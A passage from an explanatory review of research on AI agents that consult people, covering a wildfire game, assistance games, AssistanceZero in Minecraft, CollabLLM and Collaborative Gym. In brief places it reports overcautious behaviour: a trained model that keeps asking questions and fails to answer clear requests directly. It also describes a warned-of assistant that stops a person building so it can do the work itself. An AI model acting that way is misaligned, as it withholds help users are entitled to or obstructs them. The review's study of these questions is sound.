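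The boost makes the cut-off less sharp, so a small change in the slack, ε, can change the average reward by only a limited amount. Straitouri and colleagues proved this and used it to tune ε with a bandit algorithm, which finds the best of several options by trying them repeatedly. Each option is a value of ε, and each trial is a whole game played by a person.

1. The algorithm splits the range from 0 to 1 into halves and tries the midpoint of each.
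2. It drops any interval whose average reward is so far below the best that the interval is unlikely to contain the best slack.
3. It halves the remaining intervals and tries their midpoints in more games than before.
4. When it has used up its budget of games, it returns the midpoint with the best average in the last completed round.

The regret of the value it returns shrinks as the budget n grows, at a rate of

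$$n^{-1/(d+\beta)}$$

where β controls how quickly the number of trials per midpoint increases, and d is larger when nearly optimal values are spread across the range. With β at 2 and d at 1, halving the bound takes eight times as many games.

In the game, a fire spreads across a forest of 100 tiles. Each turn, the player puts out one burning tile, and the system greys out the burning tiles it doesn't permit. The reward is minus the number of tiles that catch fire. Straitouri and colleagues recruited 1,600 people online, who each played 10 games with various values of the slack ε. They then tested the tuning algorithm on the recorded data, where it found the best slack and had less regret than trying evenly spaced values with the same budget.

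At the best slack value, about 0.1, people's average reward was 29.65% higher than when they played freely and 2.31% higher than the agent's. The reward counts lost tiles, so the first figure means roughly 30% fewer tiles lost, not 30% more forest saved.

Some of this result follows from the design. The range of ε includes both the agent playing alone and the person playing freely, so the best value can't do worse on average than either. The experiment shows how much better it does. The 2% gain over the agent is statistically significant (p = 0.01), but Straitouri and colleagues appear to have chosen the best range using the same games they used to measure its advantage, which tends to exaggerate small differences. Still, they were able to compare a choice of several actions with the agent's single best one, which the web-navigation experiment couldn't do.

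The reward in the game was correct, and the players knew what it was and saw the same forest as the agent. If one tile had contained a school that the reward didn't count, the system might have greyed out the fire beside it, and the player could not have overruled it. The players' choices also didn't change the agent's scores, so the game tested set-valued policies, not critique.

The person also had to make every move, so a fire service short of staff might reasonably accept a 2% worse result and let the agent act alone. Repeating such studies on other tasks is expensive too, since this one cost £5,280 for a toy game.

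### Learning the reward first, or along the way

When nobody can write down the reward, the natural alternative to a negotiable agent is one that learns the reward before it acts. Shah and colleagues (2020) argue against this approach in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*. According to *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), Shah and colleagues showed that finding the best assistant for a person who follows a fixed policy amounts to solving a partially observable Markov decision process. The hidden part of the state is what the person wants, and the person's actions are evidence about it.

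Learning first and acting afterwards is one of the policies available in the decision problem this reduction produces, so the best assistant does at least as well as that policy by the person's true reward. It does better when it can start useful work before the answer arrives.

Suppose it is five o'clock, and the depot's new manager is in a meeting until six. The scheduler doesn't know whether she wants the fast or the cheap schedule, and the parcels need an hour's sorting either way. The right schedule is worth 10 points, the compromise is worth 7, and each hour's delay in dispatching the vans after six loses a point.

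| What the scheduler does | Vans leave | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts, then runs the compromise without asking | 6pm | 7 |
| Waits to learn what she wants, then sorts | 7pm | 9 |
| Sorts while it waits, then asks | 6pm | 10 |

The scoring can therefore favour assistance by construction, just as scoring on the given reward favours the maximiser. But the argument holds only if the agent has an accurate model of how the person behaves and someone can solve the decision problem, which is generally much harder than planning for a known reward.

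*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) shows what can happen when the first condition fails. It simulates a robot helping a person who is still learning which options give the most reward. When the robot had a correct model of how the person learned, it lowered regret for all four imperfect learning strategies tested. But when it assumed that the person already knew the best option and only occasionally failed to choose it, the pair could do worse than the person alone. A scheduler that treats a new manager's first choices as settled preferences makes the same mistake.

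### An assistant that builds houses

Laidlaw and colleagues addressed the second condition. Earlier assistance games had around ten or fewer possible goals, while theirs has more than 10^400. A person builds a house in a version of Minecraft, and an assistant that can't see the design watches and helps. Both gain a point for each block correctly placed or removed, and lose a point for each one wrongly placed or removed.

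PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, could easily build a house when it knew the design, but it was almost useless as an assistant that didn't know the design. The researchers think the feedback was too noisy, because the shared reward also depended on the person's moves and a sensible guess about the design could still be wrong. Early in training, the clearest signal was that placing blocks tended to lose points, so the assistant learned to do very little.

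Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly. The paper warns that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant may gain by stopping the person from building so that it can do the work itself.

The AssistanceZero algorithm separates guessing the design from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next. A search algorithm then uses these predictions to simulate possible sequences of moves and pick a good one.

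Training this way takes far more games than people could play, so the researchers needed a simulated builder and compared eight. The two trained purely to maximise reward finished almost the whole house within ten minutes, while real people finished 80%. One that imitated recordings of five people predicted their moves well but finished only 41%. Another that combined imitation with search finished 75% and still predicted people's moves fairly well. Assistants trained with the purely reward-maximising builders were the least helpful overall when tested with the other simulated builders.

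| Simulated builder | Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Imitation | Best PPO version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitation | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Imitation with search | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitation with search | Trained to copy a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Imitation with search | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

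The researchers then recruited 16 people, who each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with the assistant trained to copy a human, and with an expert human player, in varying order. They didn't know which assistant they had. On a five-point scale, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the copying assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

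When a participant broke one or two wrong blocks, the assistant often inferred the mistake and broke the rest, so removing a single block could fix a wall that was too tall.

Laidlaw and colleagues did not test an agent that learns a reward from feedback and then maximises it. Including one would have tested Shah and colleagues' argument directly. They explain that the usual method compares single replies, but more than half of an assistant's actions in this game are movements, and it is hard to say whether a step to the left is better than a step up. Laidlaw and colleagues' results show that an assistance game of this size is solvable and that the resulting assistant beats imitation, but not that it beats reward learning.

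The assistant also builds first and accepts correction afterwards. That works in Minecraft, where removing a block takes a moment, but a depot can't undo the disturbance after a van has woken people in the dormitory.

### Training a language model to ask

Language models usually learn from ratings of single replies, which gives them little reason to ask a question whose benefit comes later. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, rate a reply by the conversation it leads to:

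$$\text{MR}(m) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\left[R(h, m, f \mid g)\right]$$

Here m is the reply, h is the conversation so far, f is a possible continuation and g is the user's goal. To estimate the average, a second language model simulates the user for the next few turns. The score R rises with success at the task and with how engaging another model rates the conversation, and falls with the amount of text the user has to read and write. Training favours replies with higher averages.

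For example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model writes one that also converts the text to lower case and removes common words, which the user didn't request. The trained model first asks how the user wants to split the text and handle errors.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, and compared the result with the original and with a "proactive" version instructed to ask questions. In tests with simulated users, one trained version scored 36.8 for matching a target document, compared with 35.0 for the proactive version. It also wrote more programs that passed their tests (13.0% compared with 11.0%) and solved more maths problems correctly (16.5% compared with 12.5%). The paper's headline figure, an 18.5% improvement in task performance, averages relative gains, and the absolute gains are about 2 to 4 points. Interactivity scores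 rose much more, but the training reward included a similar score.

The test with people is more informative. Wu and colleagues recruited 201 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original, and people spent 10.4% less time. They also spent 15.6% less time with the trained model than with the proactive version, which one participant described as asking the same questions over and over. Teaching a model when to consult people therefore worked better than simply telling it to consult them.

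The trained model still asked too many questions, and some participants had to repeat information they had already given. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16% for the original model. But it also failed to give a direct answer to about 28% of the clear ones, up from about 10%, which would irritate a depot manager with a simple request.

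The participants had to exchange at least eight messages, so the study doesn't show how soon they would have chosen to stop. None of the three assistants maximised a stated reward for the whole task. The study compares a model trained to look ahead with models trained to give a good immediate reply.

### Working alongside an autonomous agent

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) compared agents that consult a person with agents that complete the task alone. The tasks were planning a trip, writing the related-work section of a scientific paper, and analysing a table of data. Both kinds of agent used the same language models and tools, but collaborative agents could also send the person messages and wait for them. The person could edit the shared plan or document directly, and they and the agent did not have to take turns.

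In one set of tests, a language model with hidden preferences and knowledge played the person. The collaborative agents often failed to finish within the step limit, and the quality of the finished work was mixed. The following results are for GPT-4o with the simplest collaborative design.

| Task | Finished alone | Finished with the user | Quality alone | Quality with the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
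| Travel plan | 87% | 75% | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Related work | 96% | 98% | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Data analysis | 99% | 93% | 0.41 | 0.31 |

The quality scores run from 0 to 1 and cover only finished work. Leaving out unfinished plans makes collaboration look better than it was on the travel tasks. If an unfinished plan counts as zero, the agent working alone averages 0.52 and the collaborative agent averages 0.48. A user with a tight deadline might prefer the agent that works alone.

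In the other set of tests, real people used the system through a website and judged the results. They preferred the best collaborative agent's work to an autonomous agent's in 86% of travel tasks, 74% of data analyses and 66% of related-work sections. This is fairly strong evidence that people like the results of working with an agent, but weaker evidence that those results are better, because the judges had helped to produce one of the two versions and may have rated their own work more generously.

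Shao and colleagues also found communication failures in 65% of the sessions with real people and failures of situational awareness in 40%. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may communicate better, but they may also do better when working alone.

Zhang and colleagues built ReSHAPE's travel tasks from those in Collaborative Gym. They argue that judging only the delivered plan mixes up how well the agent revised the request with how well the planner used it. If a collaborative agent understood a traveller perfectly but passed the revised request to a poor planner, Collaborative Gym would record a failure of collaboration.

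### When the user is a program

Most of these comparisons use simulated users, if only in training. Simulated users are inexpensive and repeatable, and their preferences are known exactly. But they have to respond to an agent roughly as people would, and two studies from 2026 found that they often don't.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared language models playing customers with real participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, using an agent that handled retail requests from τ-Bench, a widely used test. Tests with simulated customers underestimated the agent's performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The agent also failed in different ways with simulated customers than with real ones. The simulations matched real users least well for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English,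 so an agent tuned on simulated customers might serve those speakers less well without the test revealing it.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 τ-Bench tasks, using the same agent. The simulators were more cooperative than the people and varied less from one another. They gave more information at the start and pushed back less often when a conversation went wrong. When used as judges, many of them gave more favourable ratings than people did.

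Those faults are a problem for research on negotiable agents, because the person's role is to push back. The bias could go either way. A simulated manager who rarely objects gives the scheduler fewer corrections to learn from, which would make critique look less useful than it is. But if she mentions the school in her opening request, there is no need to show her a schedule, and a maximiser given that request would do just as well.

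Simulating a user who never makes mistakes is likely to overstate the value of asking. In the earlier off-switch example, the agent gained more than twice as much by waiting for a perfect judge as by waiting for one who errs 20% of the time.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap* still recommends simulators for quick experiments and broad comparisons between models, provided that researchers test any claims about real users on real users. Wu and colleagues and Laidlaw and colleagues both trained assistants with simulated people and then tested them with real users, and the assistants remained helpful. Laidlaw and colleagues also tested each assistant with simulated builders it had not trained with, an easy intermediate check that can expose an assistant that has merely adapted to one program's habits.

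### The studies side by side

The studies start from different kinds of incomplete information. The agent has the correct reward in some studies, but only a partial request or no statement of the goal in others. Only ReSHAPE deliberately gives the planner a specification that rules out plans the user would accept, and its users are simulated.

| Study | Baseline | Was the reward or request wrong? | People | Result | Human effort |
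|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milani Fard and Pineau, web navigation | Person alone, model alone | No | Real | Higher scores with hints, clearly so on three of four words | Person makes every move |
| Judah and colleagues, battle game | Agent that only practises | No | 10 real | Nearly all users beat the baseline | 30 minutes of teaching without practice, 60 with it |
| Straitouri and colleagues, wildfire game | Person alone, agent alone | No | 1,600 real | About 30% better than people, 2% better than the agent | Person makes every move |
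| *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* | Person alone | Person still learning the rewards | Simulated | Less regret, but possibly more if the robot ignores learning | Not a main measure |
| Laidlaw and colleagues, Minecraft | Person alone, copying assistant, human expert | Goal hidden from the assistant | 16 real | Helpfulness 3.1, against 1.7 for the copying assistant and 4.0 for the expert | Fewer building actions than alone |
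| Wu and colleagues, writing | Same model, with and without instructions to ask | Request incomplete | 201 real | Satisfaction up 17.6% on the original model | Time down 10.4%, some repeated questions |
| Shao and colleagues, three office tasks | Autonomous agent | Request incomplete | Real and simulated | Real users preferred the best collaborative agent's work in 66% to 86% of cases | Communication failures in 65% of real sessions |
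| Zhang and colleagues, travel tasks | Planner using the original request | Yes, in every task | Simulated, with verdicts checked against 20 people | 10% to 47% of plans acceptable, against 12% for the baseline | Up to 10 answers or verdicts |
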